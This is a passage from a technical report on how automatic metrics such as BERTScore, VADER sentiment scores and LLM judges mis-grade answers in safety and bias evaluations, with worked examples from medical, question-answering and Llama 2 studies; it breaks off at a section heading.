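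These weaknesses matter more when a system is optimized for the score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes an automatic search for edits that damage a text without lowering its BERTScore. Many of the edits sharply lowered other metrics. One changed "a 44 year old female car driver" to "an 44 year old" and raised the BERTScore by 0.37%.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a text from a language model's internal activity. After a round of training to favor reconstructions with high BERTScores, the system preserved slightly less of the original's gist and detail, and its average BERTScore hardly changed. Training on an LLM judge's ratings of gist or detail improved both but lowered BERTScore, so an evaluator who relied on BERTScore would have picked the less faithful system. The comparison somewhat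 favors the judge, because its ratings are closer to the final test of gist and detail.

### From "close to a safe reference" to "safe"

Some evaluators have experts write safe answers and then measure a model's safety by how similar its outputs are to those answers. This is unreliable because an unsafe text can be very similar to a safe one, as the examples above show with safe instructions and their negations.

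How well the method works depends on the kinds of mistakes a model makes. A chatbot that answers a question from scratch is unlikely to reproduce an expert's answer with a single "not" missing. If it gives dangerous advice, most of the text will probably differ from the reference. This may be why, in Lamparth and colleagues' psychiatric examples, the answers closest to the experts' were always correct. The method is riskier for systems that summarize, translate or edit an existing text, because their output is likely to resemble a good reference even when they have dropped or altered a crucial detail.

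In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 model to write handoff notes from patient records at a New York hospital. Physicians write these notes for the next team when an emergency department admits a patient to a hospital ward. The researchers used automatic metrics to compare both the model's notes and the physicians' notes with carefully edited reference notes.

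Three emergency physicians then rated both notes for 50 patients, giving 150 ratings of each kind of note. On the safety scale, 1 meant a life-threatening risk and 5 meant no identified risk. The raters assumed the worst case, in which nobody corrected the model's note before use.

| Measure | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.876 | 0.827 |
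| Completeness (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness (1–5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness (1–5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety (1–5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Safety ratings of 2 | 11 of 150 | 1 of 150 |

The model's notes were closer to the references than the physicians' notes were, but less safe. No note got a 1 for safety. Invented facts were rare and mostly harmless, and the serious problems were omissions and faulty reasoning. Raters gave the model's notes a 2 for risk from omissions in 13 cases and for risk from faulty reasoning in 11. The physicians' notes got no 2s for either.

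The comparison favored the model because it had learned from 1,500 edited notes of the same kind as the references. The physicians wrote more briefly, used more jargon and sometimes added knowledge that was not in the records, all of which can lower similarity. The study therefore shows that differences in style can affect similarity scores more than differences in safety do, not that high similarity causes danger. Hartman and colleagues also compared only averages, so the model's more similar notes could still have been safer than its less similar ones.

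A rough calculation shows why an omission has so little effect. Suppose a reference note has 300 tokens, and the candidate is identical except that it omits "allergic to penicillin". If that phrase is five tokens long and the best remaining matches for those tokens have an average similarity of 0.6, recall is (295 + 5 × 0.6) / 300 ≈ 0.993. Precision stays at 1, so F1 is about 0.997. The loss in recall is about a seventh of the gap in recall between the model's notes and the physicians'.

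A dangerous addition likewise lowers precision only slightly. Ten extra tokens that match at 0.6 would give a precision of (300 + 6) / 310 ≈ 0.987 and an F1 of 0.994. A note that a physician had completely reworded without changing its meaning might score 0.95, so ranking the three notes by BERTScore would put the safe one last.

### Proposed repairs

One approach is to train the encoder on negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews evidence that BERT often fills in a blank the same way whether or not the sentence contains "not". It also describes an experiment in which BERT completed such sentences correctly after extra training on negation, which suggests that encoders can learn the distinction. The paper proposes evaluation metrics with similar training.

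A better encoder may not be enough for BERTScore, because the final score is still an average of token similarities. The DeBERTa encoder in the 2022 news study had extra training on entailment, where negation matters a lot, but negated texts still scored above 0.8. Extra training seems more promising for metrics that produce one judgement for the whole text.

For numbers, Huang and colleagues suggest tokenizers that keep numbers whole, embeddings that represent magnitude, or a separate step that compares the numbers directly. They did not test any of these. The separate step is the easiest to build, and it would catch a dose of 50 mg in place of 5 mg. It would have to convert units to avoid flagging "7 days" in place of "1 week".

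Entailment checks test for contradictions more directly, but their results are mixed. Mehta and colleagues tested a "faithfulness" metric, which uses a language model to check whether the source material supports an answer. It scored 0.854 on changed numbers, the best result of any metric, but only 0.542 on negation, barely above chance. An LLM judge of meaning scored higher on negation, at 0.695.

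The handoff study also included an entailment-based metric, SCALE, which measures how well the patient's records support a note. Like BERTScore, it wrongly ranked the model's notes above the physicians', with scores of 0.691 and 0.456. This kind of check can't detect omissions, because a note that leaves out an allergy can still be fully supported by the records. Checking whether the note also entails the records would detect them, but it would also flag the many harmless omissions in any summary.

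*FOLBench* (Siddiqi, 2026) proposes translating both texts into formal logic and comparing the formulas. This should distinguish "Everyone loves someone" from "Someone loves everyone", which use the same words in a different order. But the method depends on a good translation. The best small model Siddiqi trained for this scored 0.788 for logical equivalence with reference formulas, compared with 0.855 for GPT-4.

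The experiments show that scores cluster within each category of sentence pair, but they include no direct comparison with BERTScore. Also, the formula meant to detect swapped roles, as printed, counts the names that two statements share and ignores their order, so "Alice is Bob's parent" and "Bob is Alice's parent" would get the maximum score.

LLM judges are currently the most practical fix, since they handled negation and opposites well in both recent comparisons. They still make mistakes with small words. In a case Siddiqi cites, a judge might treat "almost all patients recovered" as equivalent to "every patient recovered".

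Mehta and colleagues recommend combining metrics with different weaknesses, using ones that need little compute as a first filter and a language model for the final check. They did not test a combined system. Its reliability would depend on which answers the filter sends to the language model. If a team used BERTScore to approve the most similar answers and sent only the rest, an answer with a missing "not" would be approved without the final check.

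## Low similarity between a right answer and its reference

A right answer can get a low score because a reference gives only one way to answer correctly. The table gives an example of each common case. The sea-level example is from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), and the example about two film directors is from *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025). The others are invented.

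| Case | Question | Reference | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different but equally valid | Which mammal lays eggs? | The platypus. | Echidnas do. |
| Brief answer, long reference | Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | No, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Ask a pharmacist about other painkillers. | No. |
| Long answer with reasons | Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality? | yes | Two sentences that call each man American and conclude "Both are of the same nationality." |
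| Different format | How much will sea levels rise from 1990 to 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m |
| Corrected premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | Never. | She won two, in 1903 and 1911. |
| Refusal in other words | How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key? | I can't help with that. | Sorry, but I won't explain how to break into a home. |

Some of these mismatches are easy to fix. An evaluator can convert units and dates to one format before scoring and use a separate classifier to recognise refusals. Extra references help when several answers are valid, but no list of references is complete for an open-ended question, such as what to do in a military crisis.

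The reference can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a dataset question about whether *Star Wars* was a book or a film first. The reference answer is "film", although the novel came out some months earlier. They kept such references and judged answers by them, so both people and programs would have marked a model wrong for correctly answering "book".

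### What length does to precision and recall

Suppose a brief, correct answer has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70. Almost everything in it has a close match in the reference, but much of the reference has no close match in the answer. F1 is then 2 × 0.95 × 0.70 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 0.81, so the answer would fail if the pass mark were 0.85.

A long answer that covers the whole reference and adds reasons and caveats has the opposite pattern. With a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.70, its F1 is also 0.81. Someone who sees only the F1 can't tell whether the answer left something out or added something.

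Recall alone is the better score when the reference contains only what an answer must include and extra material does no harm. Longer answers may score slightly higher on recall, since each token in the reference has more tokens it can match. Precision alone is better when the reference is a full account and the answer is allowed to be brief.

BERTScore recall and precision can both be gamed. "The capital of France is Paris, Lyon or Marseille" has excellent recall against the reference "Paris", and a model can get high precision by saying very little. For safety-related answers it is usually best to report both scores, because omissions and additions can each be dangerous.

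Recall also doesn't help with every long answer. In the example about the two directors, the reference is just "yes". The answer never uses that word, so the reference has no good match and recall is low too.

The effect of length on BERTScore depends on how much the output and reference differ in length. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares BERTScore with a "factual correctness" score, for which an LLM judge reduces both texts to lists of claims. GPT-OSS 120B ranked 2nd on factual correctness but 29th on BERTScore. BERTScore correlated at −0.37 with the ratio of output length to reference length, while factual correctness correlated at about 0. But the two rankings conflicted only for the 6 of 39 models whose outputs averaged more than three times the length of the references. BERTScore's rankings of those six may be right, since a summary that is three times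 too long is a poor summary even if every claim in it is true.

*RECOM* (2026) compares models' answers to Reddit questions with several human replies to each question. These references averaged 19 words and were similar in length to the answers. Length explained only 7% of the variation in how much higher answers scored on BERTScore when paired with their own references than when paired at random. The paper recommends that evaluators report the ratio of answer length to reference length, which would let readers judge how much of a low score might be due to length.

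People may also prefer the longer answers that BERTScore penalizes. Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, asked four models to answer 50 questions in Portuguese, using no more than one short sentence for each. The Brazilian model Sabiá-3 tended to write more, and it had the lowest BERTScore precision (0.75, compared with 0.78 to 0.82 for the others) but the highest human rating for correctness (4.74 out of 5).

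Across all the answers, BERTScore's F1 had a correlation of 0.03 with the correctness ratings. This is weaker evidence against BERTScore than it seems, because the four models' average ratings were all between 4.46 and 4.74, which left little variation to predict, and the raters often disagreed with one another.

### Right answers rejected by a threshold

To grade answers as right or wrong, an evaluator has to choose a threshold, and can test that choice by counting the right answers that fall below it. Early studies of this kind looked at word matching. Bulian and colleagues collected over 23,000 human ratings of answers that did not exactly match their references, and the raters considered 55% of the answer-reference pairs equivalent. Kamalloo and Dziri (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, similarly attribute more than half of word-matching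 failures to answers with the same meaning as the reference.

Bulian and colleagues also argue that equivalence is the wrong standard, because an answer can be better than the reference. They count an answer as acceptable if it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessive. Unlike F1, this judgment can change if the answer and the reference are swapped, and it depends on the question. For example, "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question was which *teachers* are retiring. BERTScore normally receives only the two answers, so it can't use the question.

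Two later studies tested BERTScore itself against human verdicts, both using a threshold of 0.5. Wang and colleagues used answers from five systems to about 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. Balamurali and Cheng used 3,000 answers from five models to questions from five datasets. The percentages below are calculated from their published results.

| Study | Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
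|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Word matching | 20% | 4% |
| | BERTScore | 20% | 52% |
| | GPT-3.5 as judge | 20% | 12% |
| Balamurali and Cheng | BERTScore | 67% | 9% |
| | Entailment classifier | 19% | 9% |
| | GPT-4o as judge | 18% | 13% |

BERTScore made opposite errors in the two studies, even though both used the same threshold. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues put the question in front of both the answer and the reference. The shared words then match almost perfectly, which raises the scores of both right and wrong answers.

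The 67% is also less certain than the other figures. Balamurali and Cheng report nearly identical results for BERTScore and another metric, BLEURT, on every dataset. They attribute this to the threshold, but two different metrics are unlikely to agree on nearly all of 3,000 answers. They may have used one metric's scores twice by mistake.

A threshold that works for one dataset can fail on another, even within one study. In Wang and colleagues' tests, BERTScore rejected 8% of the right answers that FiD, an older system, gave on Natural Questions and 36% of those it gave on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

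The errors can also cancel out and make the grader look accurate. On Natural Questions, people judged 71.7% of answers right and BERTScore accepted 72.5%, but it misjudged 29% of individual answers. It also ranked the systems differently than people did. Bing Chat was the most accurate of the five systems by human judgment (79.9%) but the least accurate by BERTScore (64.8%). FiD, which gives very short answers, ranked first by BERTScore at 82.5%, though people accepted only 68.9% of its answers.

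The entailment classifier did about as well as GPT-4o in the second study and used far less computation. It received the question and both answers, and estimated whether the model's answer entailed the reference. Checking only this direction keeps extra reasons and caveats from counting against the model's answer, whereas they often prevent the two-way entailment that consistency tests use to group answers. The method works best with short references, since a long answer is more likely to entail one fact than a whole paragraph.

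### How length distorts rankings of uncertainty methods

Grading errors also affect research that relies on the grades, such as evaluations of uncertainty methods, which estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Researchers usually rate these methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). To compute it, they must first label each answer right or wrong, and they often do this by applying a threshold to a similarity score.

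Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied what happens when this grading is unreliable. If the grading errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, they do little damage to the ranking of methods. Let $p$ be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and $q$ the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to

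$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (p + q - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With $p = q = 0.8$, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.68, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.62. Both values are too low, but the ranking of the two methods is unchanged.

The ranking can change if the grading errors and the uncertainty scores have a common cause. As an extreme case, suppose a grader marks every answer over 20 words as wrong and every other answer as right, and an uncertainty method only counts words. The method would get a perfect AUROC of 1 even if word count is unrelated to whether the answers are actually right.

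Santilli and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of grading answers, on four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence, while the references were typically a few words long. Four people also graded each of 450 answers from one of the four, Qwen2.5-7B.

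The table shows how well some of the graders agreed with these people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and how the grades correlated with answer length. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. AlignScore is a RoBERTa model trained on entailment, fact-checking and similar tasks.

| Grader | Threshold | Agreement with people | Correlation with length |
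|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| Sentence encoder | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L, recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | none | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

AlignScore and the LLM judge agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another (0.83 to 0.86). BERTScore's agreement was close to chance, even at the best threshold the researchers could find. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, which several earlier papers had used, produced no agreement.

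ROUGE-L recall did surprisingly well for a method that needs no neural network. With a threshold of 1, it accepts an answer only if the answer contains every word of the reference in the same order. This test is sensible when the reference is a name or a date, but it would reject nearly every right answer if the references were full sentences.

The effect of length was largest for sequence probability, a common method that multiplies the probabilities a model gave to each token in its answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers get lower values, and the correlation with length was −0.9. Sequence probability had a correlation of 0.6 with the BERTScore grades but only 0.1 with the LLM judge's grades, so most of its apparent success under BERTScore seems to come from length. Methods that used only length were competitive under the word-overlap and embedding-based graders but came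 last under the LLM judge.

This matters for safety because uncertainty methods are meant to flag answers that may be wrong. A team that used BERTScore grades to choose a method could end up with one that mainly flags long answers.

One weakness of the human check is that the LLM judge and the model it graded are both from the Qwen2.5 family, and LLM judges sometimes overrate models similar to themselves. AlignScore is unrelated to Qwen and matched human judgments equally well, so this bias probably doesn't explain much of the result. The study also covered only questions with a single short answer.

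### A medical task where BERTScore did well

BERTScore looks much better in Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*. In this pilot study, six open models summarized 30 patient records for radiologists about to interpret an abdominal CT scan. Clinicians wrote the reference summaries, and experts rated all 180 model summaries on six criteria.

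BERTScore had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the experts' ratings of relevance and 0.53 with their ratings of completeness. The word-overlap metrics reached at most 0.48 and 0.49. In a separate regression analysis, BERTScore also matched the experts better than an LLM judge did (Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters):

| Expert rating | BERTScore | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.610 | 0.585 |
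| Coherence and structure | 0.406 | 0.224 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.377 | 0.247 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 0.226 | 0.217 |

(The published rows for completeness and redundancy are identical, probably because of a misprint, so they are left out here.)

Vasilev and colleagues describe BERTScore's correlation with expert opinion as significantly higher than the judge's. For relevance, the difference is only 0.025, which could easily be due to chance, since the 180 summaries cover just 30 records. The difference is larger for coherence and grammar, which is odd because BERTScore isn't designed to measure either. Weak models probably wrote summaries that were worse in every way, so a score that tracks content would also track grammar to some extent.

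Several features of the study favored BERTScore by making similarity to the reference a large part of being right. The task was narrow: summaries were supposed to contain only information relevant to one kind of scan, so two good summaries of the same record would have much the same content. The clinicians' references were also close to what the experts wanted to see.

The summaries also varied in quality. The models' average relevance ratings went from 2.4 to 3.8 out of 5, a far wider range than in the Portuguese study. Oliva and colleagues describe earlier research in which automatic metrics were better at identifying bad systems than at separating medium ones from good ones.

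The pilot's LLM judge was also weak, a small general-purpose model compressed to run on local hardware because privacy rules limit the use of commercial models on patient records. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a stronger judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, graded summaries of health records with a detailed rubric. It agreed closely with clinicians (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect) and took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. The pilot is better evidence that BERTScore can be useful on narrow tasks than that it beats LLM judges in general.

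Neither method was good at finding invented facts. The experts found nine hallucinations in one model's summaries, while each of the study's two judges found only two. In another case, the judge missed a body temperature given as 39.0 °C that should have been 36.6 °C.

Combining the methods helped somewhat. A regression that used all the metrics and the judge's ratings reached a correlation of 0.688 with the relevance ratings. But the researchers appear to have fitted and tested it on the same summaries, which would make the figure too high.

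### LLM judges as graders of correctness

For short factual answers, the evidence favors a capable LLM judge over BERTScore. The judge receives the question and can recognise that 0.5 m is 50 cm or that two American directors have the same nationality. It also separates models more clearly. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of models on Greek school exams, BERTScore scored every model between 64% and 71%, while an LLM judge scored Llama-8B at 31% and Qwen3-32B at 75% on the same exam.

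But judges make errors of their own, and the direction of the errors varies:

- **Too lenient.** GPT-4o gave the Portuguese answers an average of 4.93 for correctness, compared with 4.63 from people. The judge in *Pass or Fail?* sometimes gave a quarter of the marks to wrong answers for effort.
- **Too strict.** *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) compares judges' verdicts with human ones on 100 answers. Qwen3-32B and xVerify, a model trained specifically for grading, tended to mark right answers as wrong, while R1-Llama-8B leaned the other way.
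- **Ignoring the reference.** When asked who was the first chief minister of West Bengal, a model named Bidhan Chandra Roy. GPT-3.5 accepted this, although the reference named Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on its own knowledge instead.
- **Missing omissions.** Genovese and colleagues describe a test by Diekmann and colleagues in which five open models graded 1,080 medical answers. Their average accuracy was 95% for spotting incorrect or inappropriate content but only 68% for spotting missing content.

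In one Portuguese example, a model was asked where a certain oil well is located and wrongly replied that the text didn't specify the place. GPT-4o gave this answer full marks on every criterion. Junqueira and Moreira say that BERTScore also failed to detect the error, with an F1 of about 0.59. But that is very low compared with the models' average F1 scores, which were between 0.78 and 0.81, so BERTScore would have been a better warning than GPT-4o's marks.

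The prompt also affects a judge's accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's verdicts matched human verdicts on 69.5% of Bing Chat's long answers. Agreement fell to 55.6% when the prompt called for reasons for the verdict, but rose to 80.4% when it called for step-by-step thinking. For FiD's short answers, step-by-step thinking lowered agreement from 93.6% to 90.2%. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the result is a reason to test a judge's prompt on the kind of answers it will grade.

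The format of the verdict also matters. Balamurali and Cheng made their judges reply with a single 0 or 1. GPT-4o still did well, but Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts had almost no correlation with human verdicts (0.004). They attribute this to the format, which didn't let the small model reason before answering.

Using several judges may reduce these errors. Verga and colleagues found, according to Genovese and colleagues, that a panel of smaller models matched human judgments on TriviaQA more closely than GPT-4 did (a kappa of 0.906 against 0.841) and cost less. But in Croxford and colleagues' study of health records, single judges that reasoned step by step were more reliable than panels.

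An evaluator can correct for a judge's average error by having people grade a sample of the same answers. In Balamurali and Cheng's data, people accepted about 73% of the answers and GPT-4o accepted 63%, so a developer who relied on GPT-4o alone would have underestimated the models' accuracy by about ten percentage points. A developer who used BERTScore with a threshold of 0.5 would have estimated the accuracy at 26%.

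## How sentiment classifiers score text and enter safety evaluations

Unlike BERTScore, a sentiment classifier needs no reference text, so an evaluator can run it on anything a model writes. Some classifiers look up words in a dictionary of ratings and adjust the ratings by fixed rules. Others are neural networks trained on texts that people labeled as positive or negative.

### VADER's rules

Most of the studies below use VADER, a dictionary scorer that C. J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert published in 2014 for social-media posts. Its dictionary contains people's average ratings of words on a scale from -4 to 4. "Good" has a rating of 1.9. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the version in NLTK, a popular Python library for processing text. Its main steps are:

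1. Look up each word. Words that aren't in the dictionary count as 0.
2. Adjust for emphasis. "Very" or a similar word before a rated word moves the rating 0.293 further from zero, and "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer. The effect is a little weaker two or three words away. A rated word in capitals gains 0.733 if other words are in lower case.
3. Multiply the rating by -0.74 if a negation such as "not" or "never" occurs in the three words before it.
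4. If the text contains "but", halve the ratings before it and multiply those after it by 1.5.
5. Add up the ratings to get a sum $S$. Each exclamation mark, up to four, moves $S$ another 0.292 away from zero.
6. Convert the sum to a score between -1 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + 15}}$$

NLTK's documentation lists the same negation factor and the same 15. With these constants, four short phrases score as follows:

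| Phrase | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| very good | 1.9 + 0.293 = 2.193 | 0.49 |
| not good | 1.9 × (-0.74) = -1.406 | -0.34 |
| not very good | 2.193 × (-0.74) = -1.623 | -0.39 |

The last row shows a limit of such rules. "Not very good" is arguably milder criticism than "not good", but it scores lower because VADER strengthens "good" before reversing it.

NLTK's version also has a flaw that matters more in longer texts. To find the words before a rated word, the program searches for that word's first occurrence, so every later occurrence gets the same adjustments as the first. "Soap is good for this. Bleach is not good for this" scores 0.70 because the program misses the negation. If the sentences are swapped, the program negates both uses of "good" and the score is -0.59. Correct handling would give 0.13 in either order.

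VADER, which many recent studies still use, does well on the short texts it was built for. One of these studies, *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026), cites Hutto and Gilbert's finding that VADER's scores for tweets had a correlation of 0.881 with average human ratings. But when the 2026 study's researchers read through health posts, they found misleading scores for sarcasm, medical terms and quotations, since VADER can't tell whether someone quoting a claim accepts or rejects it.

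### Why long answers get extreme scores

The formula in step 6 flattens out as the sum grows:

| Sum | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

A 300-word chatbot answer can reach a sum of 10 with ten mildly positive words, while a tweet would need several strongly positive ones, so a calm, polite answer can score as high as an ecstatic tweet. Similarly, the negative words in a long list of hazards add up and push its score toward -1. Near the extremes, additional words change the score very little. Adding "good" raises an empty text from 0 to 0.44, but it raises a text with a sum of 10 only from 0.93 to 0.95.

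Comparing the scores of texts of different lengths is therefore risky. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) reports that language models' replies to tweets had higher VADER scores than the tweets themselves. The replies may have been friendlier, but if they were also longer, part of the difference could come from length. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) applies VADER to simulated voters' arguments about transit, partly to measure how strongly they hold their views. A voter could score as holding stronger views just by writing more.

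Labels such as "positive" also depend on a threshold, and VADER users disagree about where to set it. *About the Scoring*, from the documentation of VaderSentiment, a separate VADER package, gives 0.5 and -0.5 as typical values. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) uses 0.05 and -0.05. "Good" scores 0.44, so it is neutral by the first convention and positive by the second. A long text can easily cross either threshold, because a score of 0.5 requires a sum of only 2.24, and a score of 0.05 a sum of 0.19, regardless of length.

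Researchers have tried at least two ways around the problem. *Towards Dataset-scale and Feature-oriented Evaluation of Text Summarization* (2024) divides the sum of the word scores by the number of words. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) scores each sentence of a model's explanations and takes the highest score. Neither method is ideal for safety work, because dividing by length dilutes a single hostile sentence in a long answer and taking the highest score ignores it. Taking the lowest score would probably be more useful.

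### Neural classifiers

A neural sentiment classifier usually starts from an encoder like the ones BERTScore uses. Developers add a final layer that turns the encoder's output into one number per class, then train the whole network on labeled texts. The softmax function converts these numbers to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the numbers for positive, neutral and negative are 2.0, 0.5 and -1.0, the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, and the classifier returns "positive" with a confidence of 0.79.

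Because the encoder processes words in context, such a classifier can learn to score "the drug killed the infection" as positive, whereas VADER counts "killed" as negative. It also doesn't sum word scores as VADER does, so length alone doesn't push its score toward an extreme. But it is slower, its errors are harder to trace, and many versions cut off long texts. The emotion classifier in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, built the same way, drops everything after 512 tokens.

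A neural classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to a label, which is easy to mistake for the intensity of the sentiment. A classifier can assign a 99% probability of being positive to "The hotel was fine, thanks", although the sentence is only mildly positive. VADER's score is closer to a measure of intensity, at least for short texts.

### Blocking outputs below a threshold

The simplest safety use of a sentiment score is to filter outputs. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit for screening language-model inputs and outputs, includes a filter that scores each output with NLTK's VADER. The developer sets a threshold, and the filter flags any output that scores below it, according to Protect AI's documentation page, *Sentiment Scanner*. The page's example uses a threshold of 0.

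In Protect AI's own benchmark, the scanner took only 0.15 to 0.20 milliseconds per text, on inputs with a listed length of 61. Its stated aim is to keep interactions "constructive and positive", which is reasonable for, say, a shop's customer-service bot that shouldn't insult anyone.

A filter for dangerous advice based on the classifier's scores can flag safe advice and pass dangerous advice. If the filter flags scores below 0, it would flag "Mixing bleach and vinegar is not good", which scores -0.34, and pass "Mixing bleach and vinegar is good", which scores 0.44. An output with no words from the dictionary scores exactly 0, so it would also pass, even if it explained how to do something dangerous.

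Flattening the scale makes no difference at a threshold of 0, because the formula never changes the sign of the sum. It matters more at a lower threshold such as -0.5, which corresponds to a sum of about -2.24. A long answer can reach that sum through a few scattered warnings, while a short insult might not.

### Comparing average sentiment across groups

Researchers also use sentiment scores to look for social bias by prompting a model with text about different groups of people and comparing the tone of what it writes. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna et al., 2021) introduced a widely used set of 23,679 prompts for this purpose. Each prompt is the beginning of an English Wikipedia sentence, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". The prompts cover 43 groups defined by profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology.

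The researchers had GPT-2 and other early models complete the sentences, then scored the results with VADER and several other measures, including regard, which rates how favorably a text portrays a group. Before scoring, they replaced names and group terms with placeholders so that the scoring program's biases about those words wouldn't affect the result. They counted scores of 0.5 or more as positive and -0.5 or less as negative.

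The differences between groups were mostly small. Across the models and the original Wikipedia text, 6.9% of texts about male actors were negative, compared with 4.7% for female actors. The negative share was 8.2% for African Americans, 7.5% for European Americans, 7.0% for Hispanic and Latino Americans and 4.9% for Asian Americans. Among religious groups, it was highest for atheism (13.2%) and Islam (10.4%).

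A difference like this can arise without hostility. For example, male actors may appear in more crime and war films, whose titles and plots contain many words that VADER rates as negative.

Dhamala and colleagues also had crowd workers label 1,960 of the texts about actors. VADER's labels agreed with theirs 81% of the time, and the researchers concluded that their automatic measures approximate human judgment well. That conclusion seems too generous for sentiment. The published figures imply that the workers labeled about 75% of the texts neutral, so a program that called every text neutral would have agreed with them that often. VADER found only 53% of the texts that the workers labeled negative, and the workers agreed with only 46% of VADER's negative labels.

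The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that BOLD covers only English and may inherit Wikipedia's biases. Some groups also have very few prompts, with only 12 for Hinduism.

### Llama 2 before and after chat tuning

In 2023, Meta used BOLD and VADER to evaluate each Llama 2 model before and after chat tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The models are now obsolete, but the results are a good example of how to read such scores. The table gives average VADER scores for the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters.

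| Group | Before chat tuning | After chat tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Americans | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| African Americans | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| European Americans | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Hispanic and Latino Americans | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| American actors (male) | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| American actresses | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Judaism | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Christianity | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Islam | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Buddhism | 0.37 | 0.55 |
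| Sikhism | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Liberalism | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Conservatism | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Communism | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Fascism | -0.10 | -0.01 |

Meta reported scores for 41 groups, including 18 types of profession, and this model's average rose for all but one. This is decent evidence that chat tuning made the model's writing more positive in general and didn't make its average tone much harsher toward any one group.

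The rise in the chat models' scores is much weaker evidence that they became fairer or safer. Meta described a positive score as positive sentiment toward the people mentioned in the prompt, but VADER does not identify whom a word describes. A sentence that praises a police officer for arresting a Sikh man would raise the score for Sikhism. The scored text also included the prompt, and if the chat models wrote longer continuations, that alone could have raised their scores.

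Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. If 95 texts about a group score 0.6 and five abusive ones score -0.9, the average is still about 0.53. A higher score is also not always better. In the version with 13 billion parameters, the average for fascism rose from -0.17 to 0.16, and few people would want more positive text about fascism.

In the 70-billion version, the gap between the highest and lowest group scores shrank from 0.24 to 0.11 for race and from 0.22 to 0.08 for religion. But VADER's formula can shrink a gap even when the difference in wording stays the same. Suppose the texts about two groups have sums of 1 and 2, which give scores of 0.25 and 0.46. If chat tuning adds enough cheerful wording to raise both sums by three, the scores become 0.72 and 0.79, and the gap falls from 0.21 to 0.07.

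Meta had more direct evidence about harmful language from a separate classifier trained to detect toxic text. On prompts about minority groups, the classifier flagged 24.6% of the 70-billion-parameter model's continuations before chat tuning and almost none afterward.

### Comparing whole distributions

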